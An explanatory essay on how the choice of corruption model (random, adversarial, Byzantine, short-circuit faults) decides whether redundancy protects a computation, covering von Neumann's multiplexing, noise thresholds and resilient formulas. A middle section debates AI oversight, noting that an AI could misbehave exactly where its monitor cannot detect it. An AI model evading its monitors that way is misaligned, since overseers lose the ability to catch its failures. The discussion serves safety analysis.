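# How the choice of corruption model decides whether redundancy can protect a computation

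## What a corruption model has to state

Redundancy in computing means doing a computation several times and combining the results, usually by majority vote, so that the answer is right even if some parts fail. Spacecraft, aircraft controls and data centres rely on it, and people who work on AI safety have argued over whether several AI systems could keep one another in check in the same way. How much protection redundancy gives depends on what can go wrong. A *corruption model* specifies which parts of a computation may fail, how many may fail, who or what chooses them, and what they may then output.

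We can draw a computation as a graph in which each step is a node and arrows carry the output of one step to the next. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started, so computer scientists call this a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), or simply a *computation graph*. In a logic circuit, the nodes are gates, which take in bits (0 or 1) and output a bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In a feed-forward neural network, the nodes are neurons, which add up weighted numbers and pass the result to the next layer. Either kind of computation keeps its *integrity* if its final output is the one the uncorrupted computation would have given, even if some intermediate steps were corrupted.

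### Three copies and a vote

The simplest redundant design is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a module receive the same input and a *voter* outputs whatever at least two of them output. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) calculated how much this design improves reliability, and credited the basic idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose each copy outputs one bit and is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. The result is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which for p = 0.01 is 0.000298, about one thirty-fourth of the error rate of a single copy.

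The gain from voting shrinks as the copies get worse. It disappears at p = 0.5, and above that voting does harm. This matters for machines that wear out, because p rises with time. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, with no repairs. One copy survives that long with probability 0.37. Three copies of the whole computer, with a vote at the end, survive with probability only 0.31, because two of the three must last. The average lifetime also drops. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of university course notes, gives the triple a mean time to failure five sixths as long as a single copy's.

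The remedy is to vote more often. If designers split the same computer into 60 modules, triplicate each and vote after each one, reliability rises to 0.95, assuming perfect voters. With voters that fail one time in a thousand, Lyons and Vanderkulk found that reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules and that reliability peaks at about 0.988, with around 1,000 modules. Beyond that, reliability falls towards zero because each extra module adds voters that can fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk also used three voters at each stage instead of one, so that a single bad voter spoils only one of the three copies downstream.

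### The questions

The figure of 0.000298 depends on choices that any corruption model has to state. The most important is probably who or what picks the faulty parts. A *random fault* strikes each part with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. In von Neumann's circuits, noise flips each gate's output in this way. *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (2018) points out that no such circuit can be right with probability better than 1 − p, because the last gate may flip. An *adversarial fault* is placed by an opponent who knows the design and chooses the worst parts to corrupt, within a stated limit. The model may also let the opponent see the input before choosing.

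A limit on how many parts may fail means little unless the model also specifies whether it applies to each path, each layer or the whole computation. In *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018) allow failures in less than a fifth of the gates on any path from an input to the output. They contrast this with an older theorem by Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, which allows a fixed total anywhere in the circuit. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) count failed neurons layer by layer. These limits permit different patterns of failure. A tree of two-input gates ten levels deep has 512 gates at the bottom and one at the top, 1,023 in all. A limit of one gate in ten on every path lets an opponent corrupt the entire bottom level, which is half the circuit. A limit of ten gates in total permits far fewer failures, but the opponent can still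 corrupt every gate on one path, including the output gate.

A corruption model also has to state what a faulty part may output. After a *crash fault* the part sends nothing more, while after a *Byzantine fault* it may send anything. This difference affects how many copies a design needs if it is meant to survive at most f faulty parts. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives the number as 2f + 1 for Byzantine faults, so that the correct copies still form a majority. If faulty copies stop and the other parts can detect this, f + 1 copies are enough, because any output that arrives is right.

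Braverman and colleagues study a milder fault, the *short-circuit error*, in which a gate outputs one of its inputs instead of the correct result. An AND or OR gate with this fault still gives the right answer whenever its inputs agree. If the last gate in a circuit receives two matching, correct signals, a fault in that gate alone therefore can't corrupt the output. Under von Neumann's noise, a fault in the last gate makes the output wrong even when the gate's inputs are correct.

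A Byzantine part may also send different values to different receivers. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call these inconsistent failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Suppose a broken sensor sends 5 to one copy, 7 to another and 9 to the third. The three copies then disagree even though each computes correctly from the value it received. Getting the copies to agree on a common input is the problem of Byzantine agreement, which has its own large theory.

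A corruption model has to state whether faults are independent. This is easy to forget because the usual limit, that at most so many out of n machines fail together, leaves it implicit. In *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring argue that this limit assumes independent failures, which is a poor fit for security. If a certain malformed message crashes one of several identical servers, it crashes them all, and an attacker will send it to all of them. The three propose listing which sets of machines may fail together. For example, machines 1 and 2 might fail together because they run the same operating system, while 3 and 4 fail only individually. Dependence can also run one way. An intruder who breaks into a server may reach every client that downloads code from it, even though breaking into a client gives no access to the server.

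Finally, a corruption model has to state whether the voter itself can fail. If it can, Schneider points out, a system with a single voter cannot tolerate even one arbitrary fault, since that fault may be in the voter. Adding copies of the computation does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Parhami notes in *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* that voting circuits grow faster than the number of inputs they compare, and that their failures tend to be critical.

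Here is the same three-copy design, with one-bit outputs, under several corruption models. The voter's 0.001 probability of failure is illustrative, and a failed voter always outputs the wrong bit.

| Corruption model | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Each copy fails independently with probability 0.01; perfect voter | 0.000298 |
| The same, but the voter fails with probability 0.001 | about 0.0013 |
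| Each copy fails with probability 0.01, always all three together; perfect voter | 0.01 |
| An opponent controls one copy; the other two and the voter are sound | 0 |
| An opponent controls one copy; the other two fail independently with probability 0.01; perfect voter | 0.0199 |
| An opponent controls two copies, or the voter | 1, whenever the opponent likes |

With the imperfect voter, most of the remaining errors come from the voter. The row with 0.0199 combines two models that textbooks usually keep separate, one in which an opponent controls a single copy and one in which copies fail by accident. The opponent alone can never outvote two sound copies. But when the opponent's copy always votes wrong, an accidental failure in either of the other two is enough to make the result wrong. The triple then errs about twice as often as one untouched copy.

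### Two meanings of "bounded"

Corruption can be "bounded" in two senses. A *bounded count* limits the number or fraction of corrupt parts, while a *bounded output* limits how large a wrong value a corrupt part can send. Warns and colleagues draw a matching distinction between the structural aspect of a failure model, which covers what parts may fail together, and the functional aspect, which covers how a single part may misbehave.

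A small example shows why a corruption model has to state the limit on how many copies are corrupt separately from the limit on what a corrupt copy can report. Five copies measure a temperature whose true value is 20 degrees, and one copy is corrupt. If the system averages the five readings and no copy can report more than 100, the corrupt copy can raise the average by at most 16 degrees. With 500 copies and one corrupt, it can raise the average by at most 0.16 degrees. Without a limit on the readings, a single corrupt copy can move the average by any amount, however many sound copies there are.

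If the median replaces the average, a bound on the number of corrupt readings is sufficient. Schneider observes that when at most f of 2f + 1 readings are corrupt, the median either equals a correct value or lies between two of them, so a corrupt copy can't push the result outside the range of correct values, even by sending a million. The part that computes the median still has to work correctly.

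### Who controls the output?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, framed this difficulty in terms of an intelligent adversary. If three copies of a program vote on the output, the code that counts the votes is a single point of failure. This may be tolerable if corruption is random, since that code is a tiny share of the whole program and errors will mostly land elsewhere, but an adversary would target it. Ngo therefore asked whether the sound copies could overpower the corrupt ones and take control of a single output channel, without any small mechanism in between that an adversary could capture. He suspected that the answer depends on what the copies run on. If they share the tape of an ordinary Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that does one step at a time, a corrupt copy can loop forever and keep the others from running.

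One respondent told Ngo that the question has no answer until someone limits what the adversary can do, because nothing works against an unlimited adversary. The respondent said Ngo should first state what the system must do and what the adversary can do, then either find a design or prove that none exists. The respondent cited hardware that works as long as at most N transistors are corrupt, and the theory of Byzantine agreement. Ngo accepted a limit on the amount of corruption, but he objected that Byzantine agreement, as he understood it, gives each machine its own output, whereas he wanted one output under joint control.

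Engineers had built something close to what he describes. Schneider gives the example of a wing flap driven by 2f + 1 actuators, arranged so that the flap moves with the majority when they disagree. The Space Shuttle used a version of this. According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, part of a NASA account of the Shuttle's design, several command channels pushed hydraulically on a common stage, and if one diverged, the combined force of the rest overpowered it, without a separate circuit to count votes. The scheme works because each channel can push only so hard (a bounded output) and few channels fail at once (a bounded count). It does not protect the power actuator that received the summed command. Schneider's general view is that whatever reads the outputs leaving a system performs the decisive vote, and the designer has to assume that this reader is sound.

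Another participant suggested that Ngo consider computation graphs, such as neural networks, instead of Turing machines. They said redundancy makes the graph robust again if corrupted nodes can send only bounded outputs, but not if those outputs are unbounded. The unbounded case need not be a concern, since no physical quantity is infinite.

This claim still needs testing. The negative half, that redundancy cannot protect against unbounded outputs, holds for neural networks with ordinary weighted sums, where El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the network cannot survive even one Byzantine neuron whose output has no limit. It fails for a graph that ends in an uncorrupted median node. The positive half, that redundancy can protect against bounded outputs, looks doubtful as stated, because a logic gate can output only 0 or 1, and one corrupt gate at the end of a circuit still reverses the answer.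 Protection presumably depends on how large the bound is relative to the error the final output can tolerate, and on how much weight any one node carries, so a finite but enormous physical limit would not help.

### Random failures or an opponent

Ngo's adversary is part of a wider dispute over whether reliability engineering, which was developed for random failures, applies to AI systems that may work against their operators. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), John Wentworth compared using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argued that such plans fail as soon as something unforeseen happens, and that something always does. He took the image from a comic essay in which James Mickens mocked the idea of using software to correct faulty hardware.

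Several engineers replied that software routinely corrects faulty hardware. Memory chips carry error-correcting codes, networks attach checksums to messages, data centres constantly lose disks without losing data, and safety-critical systems run the same program on three or more computers and compare the results. One engineer added that if an AI fails with some probability and a monitor misses the failure with some other probability, the chance of disaster is the product of the two, which can be far smaller than either.

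The other side answered that all these techniques depend on failures being random and mostly independent. Disks from the same batch, for example, tend to fail together, so their failures aren't independent. A checksum catches a randomly flipped bit, but someone who alters the data on purpose can alter the checksum to match, which is why security engineers use cryptographic signatures. A dangerous AI would fail the way an attacker makes things fail, by steering towards the case nobody covered, which makes this a security problem.

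The objection seems right about the arithmetic. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent; in general, the second factor has to be the chance that the monitor fails *given that* the AI has already failed. With 0.01 for each, independence gives 0.0001. If the AI misbehaves only where the monitor cannot detect it, the second factor is 1 and the result is 0.01. Redundancy can still protect against an opponent. A sound voter with 2f + 1 copies withstands f malicious ones however clever they are, and Schneider includes malice and collusion in his definition of Byzantine failure. But an opponent removes the usual reason for believing that at most f copies will fail. Engineers typically choose f from failure statistics for the components, Schneider notes, and such statistics are little help in predicting the actions of someone who has broken one copy and can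 break identical copies in the same way.

Wentworth and his critics also disagreed about whether adding a safeguard can do harm. One commenter argued that adding safeguards must lower the odds of all of them failing together, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. Wentworth replied that this is true only of safeguards that cannot themselves cause a failure. Lyons and Vanderkulk's surplus voters, for example, can cause one.

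The argument came up again with a later essay, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability). The essay mainly argues that high-reliability engineering starts from an exact account of what a device must do and in what conditions, and that nobody can write one for an AI that is supposed to found and run an innovative company. A commenter with a background in distributed systems was more hopeful, reasoning that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their operators intend, or if all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time, the task becomes building a reliable system from unreliable parts.

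A corruption rate of one in a thousand can describe two different corruption models. If one AI in a thousand is corrupt, the sound majority will almost always outvote it. If every AI is corrupt a thousandth of the time, the value of voting depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Copies of a single model may well do so, and then the vote changes nothing. Dung and Mai raise the same issue about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Layering several imperfect techniques makes sense to the extent that they fail under different conditions.

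## Proofs for random, independent faults

The earliest theorems about redundancy assume random faults. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a circuit can compute reliably when every part is unreliable, including the parts that vote. In his model, each gate outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of the other gates and of the data.

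### How errors accumulate

A circuit that only has to preserve one bit can pass it along a chain of gates that should each copy their input but flip it with probability ε. Let ρ be the probability that the bit is correct before a gate. It is correct after the gate if it was correct and the gate worked, or if it was wrong and the gate flipped it back. The new probability is therefore (1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ), so each gate multiplies the distance between ρ and ½ by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a bit that starts out correct is still correct with probability 0.91 after 10 gates and 0.57 after 100. After 1,000 gates, the probability is almost exactly ½. Von Neumann called this end state irrelevance because the output no longer depends on the input.

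Redundancy can stop the decay, but the last gate still keeps the error rate on a single output wire from falling below ε. The realistic aim is to hold the error rate slightly above ε throughout the computation.

### Voting with an unreliable voter

Suppose three copies of a circuit are each wrong with probability η, independently, and feed a majority gate that fails with probability ε. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as in triple modular redundancy. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives the output's error probability:

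η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A long computation needs many such votes, so von Neumann looked at what happens when η* becomes the η of the next round. With ε = 0.01 and a starting error rate of 0.2, successive votes give 0.112, 0.044, 0.016, 0.0107 and 0.0103, and there the sequence settles. The resting points are the values at which η* = η. One of them is always ½, where the output is irrelevant. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic, (1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0, with the solutions

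η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

The error rate has two further resting points when ε is below 1/6. Every starting value below ½ moves toward the lower one, which is roughly ε + 3ε² for small ε. The other is its mirror image above ½. At ε = 1/6 both merge with ½, and from that value of ε upward every vote makes the error rate worse, whatever it was. The result is poor even somewhat below the limit. Gates that fail 8% of the time hold the error rate at about 11%, and gates that fail 15% of the time hold it at about 31%.

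These votes only preserve a bit. When a gate computes something, its correct inputs may differ, and one wrong input can then be enough to make the output wrong. For this case von Neumann used the cruder bound ε + 3η, which is always larger than η. His construction therefore alternates voting with computing. It makes three copies of everything computed so far, votes on each signal to bring its error rate down to η*, and then computes the next step, which raises the rate to at most ε + 3η*. The scheme works if this is no larger than the original η, which is possible only for ε below 0.0073. At that limit the error rate settles at 6%. Holding it at 2% requires gates that fail at most 0.41% of the time.

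The limit of 0.0073 is specific to this construction. Hajek and Weller (1991) calculated in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that voting several times between computing steps raises it to 0.09471. Circuit size is a worse problem. Each vote needs three independent copies of everything before it, so each extra level of depth triples the circuit, and a computation μ steps deep needs about 3^μ gates. Von Neumann considered 160 steps a modest depth for an ordinary calculation, but a circuit that deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

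### Multiplexing

His second construction, *multiplexing*, avoids both the tripling and the limit set by the last gate. It replaces each wire of the original circuit with a bundle of N wires that are all supposed to carry the same bit. A few wires in a bundle can be wrong at any time without harm, so the design only has to keep the fraction of wrong wires small.

N gates replace each gate of the original circuit. The first gate takes the first wire of each incoming bundle, the second takes the second wire, and so on. This *executive* stage does the computing, and it tends to make errors more common. Suppose it takes the majority of three bundles, two of which carry 1 with 5% of their wires wrong, while the third correctly carries 0. An output wire is then wrong if either of its two inputs that should be 1 is wrong, so nearly 10% of the output wires are wrong.

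A *restoring* stage then splits every wire of the bundle into three branches, shuffles the branches and feeds them in threes into N majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the new ones will be, so the 10% falls to under 3%, plus whatever errors the restoring gates add. The shuffle is essential because a gate fed all three branches of one wire would receive identical signals and could not correct an error. Von Neumann called for a random permutation and thought that most complicated ones would do. He suggested a specific candidate but did not prove that it works.

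He carried out the statistics for NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and which suffice to build any circuit. For these, restoring takes two layers, so each original gate becomes 3N gates. The best reading rule he found counts a bundle as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. Multiplexing then works for ε below 0.0107, and above that limit the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed floor, however thick the bundles. At ε = 0.005, von Neumann estimated how often a single multiplexed operation malfunctions. A later editor recalculated the values and found them somewhat too low:

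| Wires per bundle (N) | Von Neumann's estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should average eight hours between errors. In eight hours the tubes operate 1.4 × 10¹³ times, so each operation may malfunction with a probability of at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Interpolating in the table gives N = 14,000 wires per bundle, and the recalculated values barely change this. At three gates per wire, the machine would need about 105 million tubes. He called the technique impractical for the components of his day, though perhaps not for later ones. With bundles of this size, adding 25% more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

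Multiplexing largely overcomes the objection that a voter can fail. It divides the voting among N small gates, so no single gate's failure would matter, and each can be as unreliable as any other gate in the circuit.

Somebody or something must still decide whether at least 93% of the final bundle carries 1. If a circuit of the same unreliable gates does this and reports the answer on one wire, the error rate is again at least ε. The designer can build the final reader from better parts or let the whole bundle act on the world directly, as the Space Shuttle's hydraulic channels did. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, treated decoding as an outside observer's interpretation of the result and pointed out that the next computation can use the encoded result directly. He also identified the wiring as a second part that von Neumann exempted from failure. The shuffles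 need long, tangled connections, and longer real wires are more likely to fail.

### The cost in gates

Multiplexing needs far fewer gates than repeated tripling because the failure probability falls exponentially with N. In a circuit of m gates, each operation must fail with a probability well below 1/m, which requires N to grow only in proportion to log m. The reliable circuit then has O(m log m) gates, or at most a constant times m log m. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the proof that a logarithmic factor is enough for every function.

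Some functions cannot be computed reliably with less redundancy than this. Dobrushin and Ortyukov announced this result in 1977, but their proof contained errors. Pippenger and colleagues supplied a correct proof for parity, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1. The proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires, so that every wire flips its bit with some small probability δ. If the circuit reads an input bit through w wires, all w are wrong with probability δ^w, and the rest of the circuit cannot recover that bit. Parity depends on every bit, so one such loss is enough to make the answer wrong.

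With a million inputs, δ = 0.01 and three wires per input, about one bit in a million is lost in this way, and the parity is wrong with probability at least 0.43. A fourth wire per input reduces this lower bound to 0.01. The number of wires per input has to grow with log n, so the total is at least order n log n.

Gács and Gál (1994) proved the more general statement in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*. The *sensitivity* s of a function is the largest number of bits in any single input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Any reliable circuit for the function needs at least a constant times s log s noisy gates. Parity of n bits has s = n, and so does OR, because when all inputs are 0, flipping any one of them changes the output. As *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* points out, even the OR of n bits therefore needs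 order n log n noisy gates, whereas n − 1 perfect two-input gates would be enough.

These are worst cases. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) showed that for "almost all" Boolean functions, noise raises the number of gates needed by only a constant factor. This is consistent with the n log n lower bound, because most functions of n bits need exponentially many gates even without noise.

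### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's 1/6 is the point at which a three-input majority gate stops helping, but a better design might tolerate more. The exact answers cover only *formulas*, circuits in which each gate sends its output to just one other gate, so that the graph is a tree. In a general circuit, several gates may use the same intermediate result.

Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, gave the first proof of a limit below ½. For formulas of gates with k inputs the limit was ½ − 1/(2k), or 1/3 for k = 3. Hajek and Weller then proved that for k = 3 the true value is 1/6. No three-input gate preserves a bit better than majority does when the noise is that high, and below 1/6 they could build a reliable formula for any function. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*,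 extended the result to every odd k. Formulas can compute reliably if and only if ε is below

½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 3 this is ½ − 2/(3 · 2), which is 1/6 as it should be.

This follows from the shape of the majority map. For k = 3 and a perfect gate, the curve has a slope of 3/2 at η = ½, and noise multiplies that slope by 1 − 2ε. Voting helps only if the slope stays above 1, because otherwise error rates just below ½ drift up to ½. Setting (1 − 2ε) · 3/2 = 1 gives ε = 1/6. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, does this calculation for majority gates of any odd size. The resulting expression looks different but is equal to the one above.

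For general circuits, only an upper limit on the tolerable noise is known, which Evans and Schulman found in earlier work. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information its inputs carry about any given bit. A signal can make up for this loss by travelling along many paths, but in a circuit of k-input gates the number of paths grows at most k-fold per level. If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, which means ε is at least ½ − 1/(2√k), the added paths can't offset the loss, and no circuit can reliably compute functions of many inputs.

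The same argument shows that noise raises the minimum circuit depth for functions of many inputs by a factor of about log k / log(k(1 − 2ε)²). With three-input gates, the minimum depth rises by only 4% at ε = 0.01 but by a factor of 14 at ε = 0.2.

| Inputs per gate | Formulas: exact limit on ε | General circuits: impossible at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.276 |
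| 7 | 0.271 | 0.311 |

Formulas are a special case of circuits, so circuits also work below the first limit. Nobody has settled whether they work between the limits in the two columns. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, suspected that the formula limits also hold for circuits and that circuits are just harder to analyse. Sun still listed the gap between 0.167 and 0.211 as unresolved. Work from 2026 addresses other questions. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) derives limits for noisy gates whose signals take more than two values. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) applies Evans and Schulman's older circuit bound to a receiver built from noisy logic and does not attempt a new theory of thresholds.

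The constructions that work all the way up to the exact limits need every gate to fail with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". For formulas of two-input gates, the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886. Unger proved that, at some noise rate below this limit, formulas work if every gate has that rate but fail for almost every function if an opponent may make some of the gates perfect.

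Roughly, a signal near the limit can be preserved only by using NOR gates (which output 1 only if both inputs are 0) on wires that carry 0 about 61% of the time. Noise at the limiting rate keeps the wires at that balance, but perfect gates push them away from it. In practice, a manufacturer usually promises *at most* some failure rate, so designers need the lower limits that still hold when gates fail less often. For formulas of three-input gates, Hajek and Weller cite Pippenger's result that 0.08415, about half of 1/6, is safe.

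### Machines that must repair their own organisation

All these circuits have fixed wiring that determines which signals each voter compares. Gács asked what happens without it, in a *cellular automaton*, which is a row of identical cells that each update based on their immediate neighbours. The obvious way to store a bit is to write it in every cell and have each cell take the majority of itself and its two neighbours. This corrects an isolated error, but two adjacent wrong cells form a majority in each other's neighbourhoods and stay wrong. If errors occur with probability p, such pairs appear at a given place about once in p⁻² steps. Gács expected the memory to be lost after roughly that time, though nobody had quite proved it.

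In two dimensions, a simple local vote works. Under a rule due to Andrei Toom, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. The north-eastern corner of any island of errors has two correct neighbours that outvote it, so the island shrinks from that corner. In a single row, cells have to carry information from one end of a long island to the other to determine which side is wrong. That requires a division of labour among the cells, which errors can also destroy.

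Gács solved this with a hierarchy of simulated automata. Each block of cells simulates one cell of a larger automaton, blocks of those cells simulate the cells of a still larger one, and every level runs the same error-correcting program. The lowest level repairs small, common clusters of errors, and higher levels repair the larger, rarer ones. The overhead in space and time is a power of the logarithm of the size of the computation.

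Çapuni and Gács (2021), in *A reliable Turing machine*, did the same for a Turing machine, which has a single head working on one long tape. They had to weaken the fault model first. If every tape cell could decay at every step, a constant fraction of the tape would go bad while the head repaired a few cells, and protecting the computation seems hopeless. In their model, the tape keeps what the head wrote, and faults can affect only the symbol the head writes, its new internal state or the direction in which it moves.

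The lowest level of their machine resembles triple redundancy in time. The head does the main work of each simulated step three times, records the results on separate tracks of the tape, and changes the stored data only after a majority vote. It also moves in short zigzags to detect damage to its own bookkeeping before it goes far astray. This handles short, well-separated bursts of faults. But if the head fails once in a thousand steps, five faults in a row occur about once in 10¹⁵ steps, and a long enough computation will encounter bursts of any given length. A long burst can ruin all three results together, along with the markers that show where each block of tape begins. Any single layer of voting therefore fails eventually, so the hierarchy of simulations has to repair damage at every scale.

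With it, Çapuni and Gács proved that arbitrarily long computations end correctly with a probability of at least 1 − O(ε), with a slowdown that grows a little faster than any fixed power of log t for a computation of t steps. The result bears on Ngo's suspicion that copies sharing a Turing machine's tape can't be protected, because a corrupt one could loop forever. In Çapuni and Gács's model, a fault lasts for one step and the machine follows the correct instructions again at the next, because the program is part of the hardware and faults cannot alter it. The model does not cover an opponent who could rewrite the program.

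### What the proofs need from chance

Several of these theorems hold under a weaker assumption than independence. Çapuni and Gács allow faults to influence one another as long as, for any given set of j moments, the probability of faults at all of them is at most ε^j. According to Unger, reliable computation is also possible if an opponent adjusts each gate's failure rate to the data, provided the rates stay below a small enough constant.

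A common cause violates this condition. Suppose that in von Neumann's 2,500-tube machine a voltage surge disturbs a tenth of the wires in some bundle once in a billion operations. The bundle then no longer meets the 93% rule, and the malfunction rate is at least 10⁻⁹ instead of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Adding wires does not lower this rate, because the surge disturbs a tenth of those too.

He knew that the model was too simple. At the start of his treatment of error, he said it would be much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on the state of the network and on each other, but he used the simpler model. Near the end, he called a constant failure probability, independent of time and of earlier inputs, "an unrealistic assumption". A gate may fail more often on some inputs than on others, its failure rate may change with age or surroundings, and gates may differ from one another. He wrote that redoing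 the estimates for that case "will not be attempted here".

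## Proofs for an adversary who chooses the faulty gates

Multiplexing works because random faults rarely concentrate in one bundle of wires. An adversary who can choose where the faults go needs only one fault, because flipping the gate that produces the answer makes it wrong whatever the rest of the circuit does. Kalai and Saxena (2025) point out in *Polynomial Size, Short-Circuit Resilient Circuits for NC* that no circuit can therefore withstand even one such fault. One of Ngo's respondents had cited hardware that works as long as at most N transistors are corrupt. No such hardware exists, even for N = 1, if the corrupt components are logic gates that may output anything and the circuit has a single output wire.

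Theorists have had to weaken the adversary or the goal to prove anything. Most of the work restricts what a faulty gate may output. Some of it allows an approximate answer, and some aims only to detect tampering or to protect secrets.

### Gates that can only repeat an input

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma introduced the short-circuit error, in which the adversary may replace a two-input gate with any function g for which g(0,0) = 0 and g(1,1) = 1. In effect, the adversary chooses which of its two inputs the gate outputs. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a builder whose box of OR gates contains some AND gates that look the same.

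The engineering argument for the model is that short circuits and broken connections are more common than other faults. Some of these faults fit the condition, such as an AND gate with one input stuck at 1, which repeats the other input. But a gate whose output is stuck at 1 outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0, which the condition forbids.

A single AND gate computing x AND y has no protection. If x = 0 and y = 1, the adversary can make it output y, giving 1 instead of 0. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao, 2012) describes a simple remedy. Its smallest useful case is a tree of seven AND gates in three levels, with eight inputs at the bottom. Each input has a three-letter address that records whether the path from the output gate turns left (L) or right (R) at each gate. The four inputs with at least two Ls carry x, and the other four carry y. From left to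 right, the bottom gates then receive (x, x), (x, y), (x, y) and (y, y).

Suppose again that x = 0 and y = 1, and that the adversary short-circuits all four bottom gates. The adversary can make the two middle gates output 1. But the leftmost gate receives 0 on both inputs, so it can only output 0, and the AND gates above carry that 0 to the output.

The tree survives any pattern with at most one bad gate on each path. If x is 0, we can trace a path down from the output that turns left at every sound gate and follows the short circuit at a bad one. At least two of its three turns are to the left, so it ends at a copy of x. Every gate on this path outputs 0, because a sound AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, and a bad gate repeats the input it is connected to. If y is 0, the same argument works with left and right exchanged. Two bad gates on one path can break the tree.

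The design still contains a majority vote, but no gate counts the votes because the vote is built into how the designer assigned x and y to the bottom of the tree. The model doesn't let the adversary change that assignment. The design comes close to what Ngo asked for, a single output with no small mechanism that an adversary could capture, but only against an adversary limited to short circuits.

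### How many bad gates

An adversary who controls every gate on a path from an input to the output can make each gate pass on the value it receives along that path, so the output equals that input. Any guarantee therefore requires a limit on the number of faulty gates on each path, either directly or through a limit on the total.

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma limited the adversary to a total of e short circuits. They showed how to convert any circuit of s gates into one of O(e·s + e^1.59) gates that survives them. The new circuit runs a number of copies of the original proportional to e, so that most contain no bad gate, and combines their outputs with a majority circuit that itself resists short circuits. They also proved that even a circuit for AND needs at least order e log e / log log e gates to survive e short circuits. This bound grows faster than e, so no design can survive a fixed fraction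 of bad gates placed anywhere in a large circuit.

Kalai and colleagues proved that a formula can be converted into one that tolerates a fixed fraction of bad gates on *each path*, even if the adversary knows the whole design and chooses the bad gates after seeing the input. With two-input gates, the new formula works if fewer than 1/10 of the gates on every path are bad. With three-input gates, the limit is 1/6. The conversion is efficient and increases the formula's size polynomially.

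This model is neither stronger nor weaker than von Neumann's, since the adversary chooses where the faults occur but the faults are milder. It does avoid the limit that random flips place on the reliability of circuits with many outputs. If each gate flips with probability 0.01, a circuit with 64 output wires gets them all right with probability at most 0.53. Under random short circuits at a low enough constant rate, the formulas of Kalai and colleagues can have many outputs and still fail with a probability that shrinks as the formulas grow.

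### Turning a formula into a conversation

The proof uses a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised. Alice holds an input x on which the formula should output 0, and Bob holds an input y on which it should output 1. They have to find a position where x and y differ.

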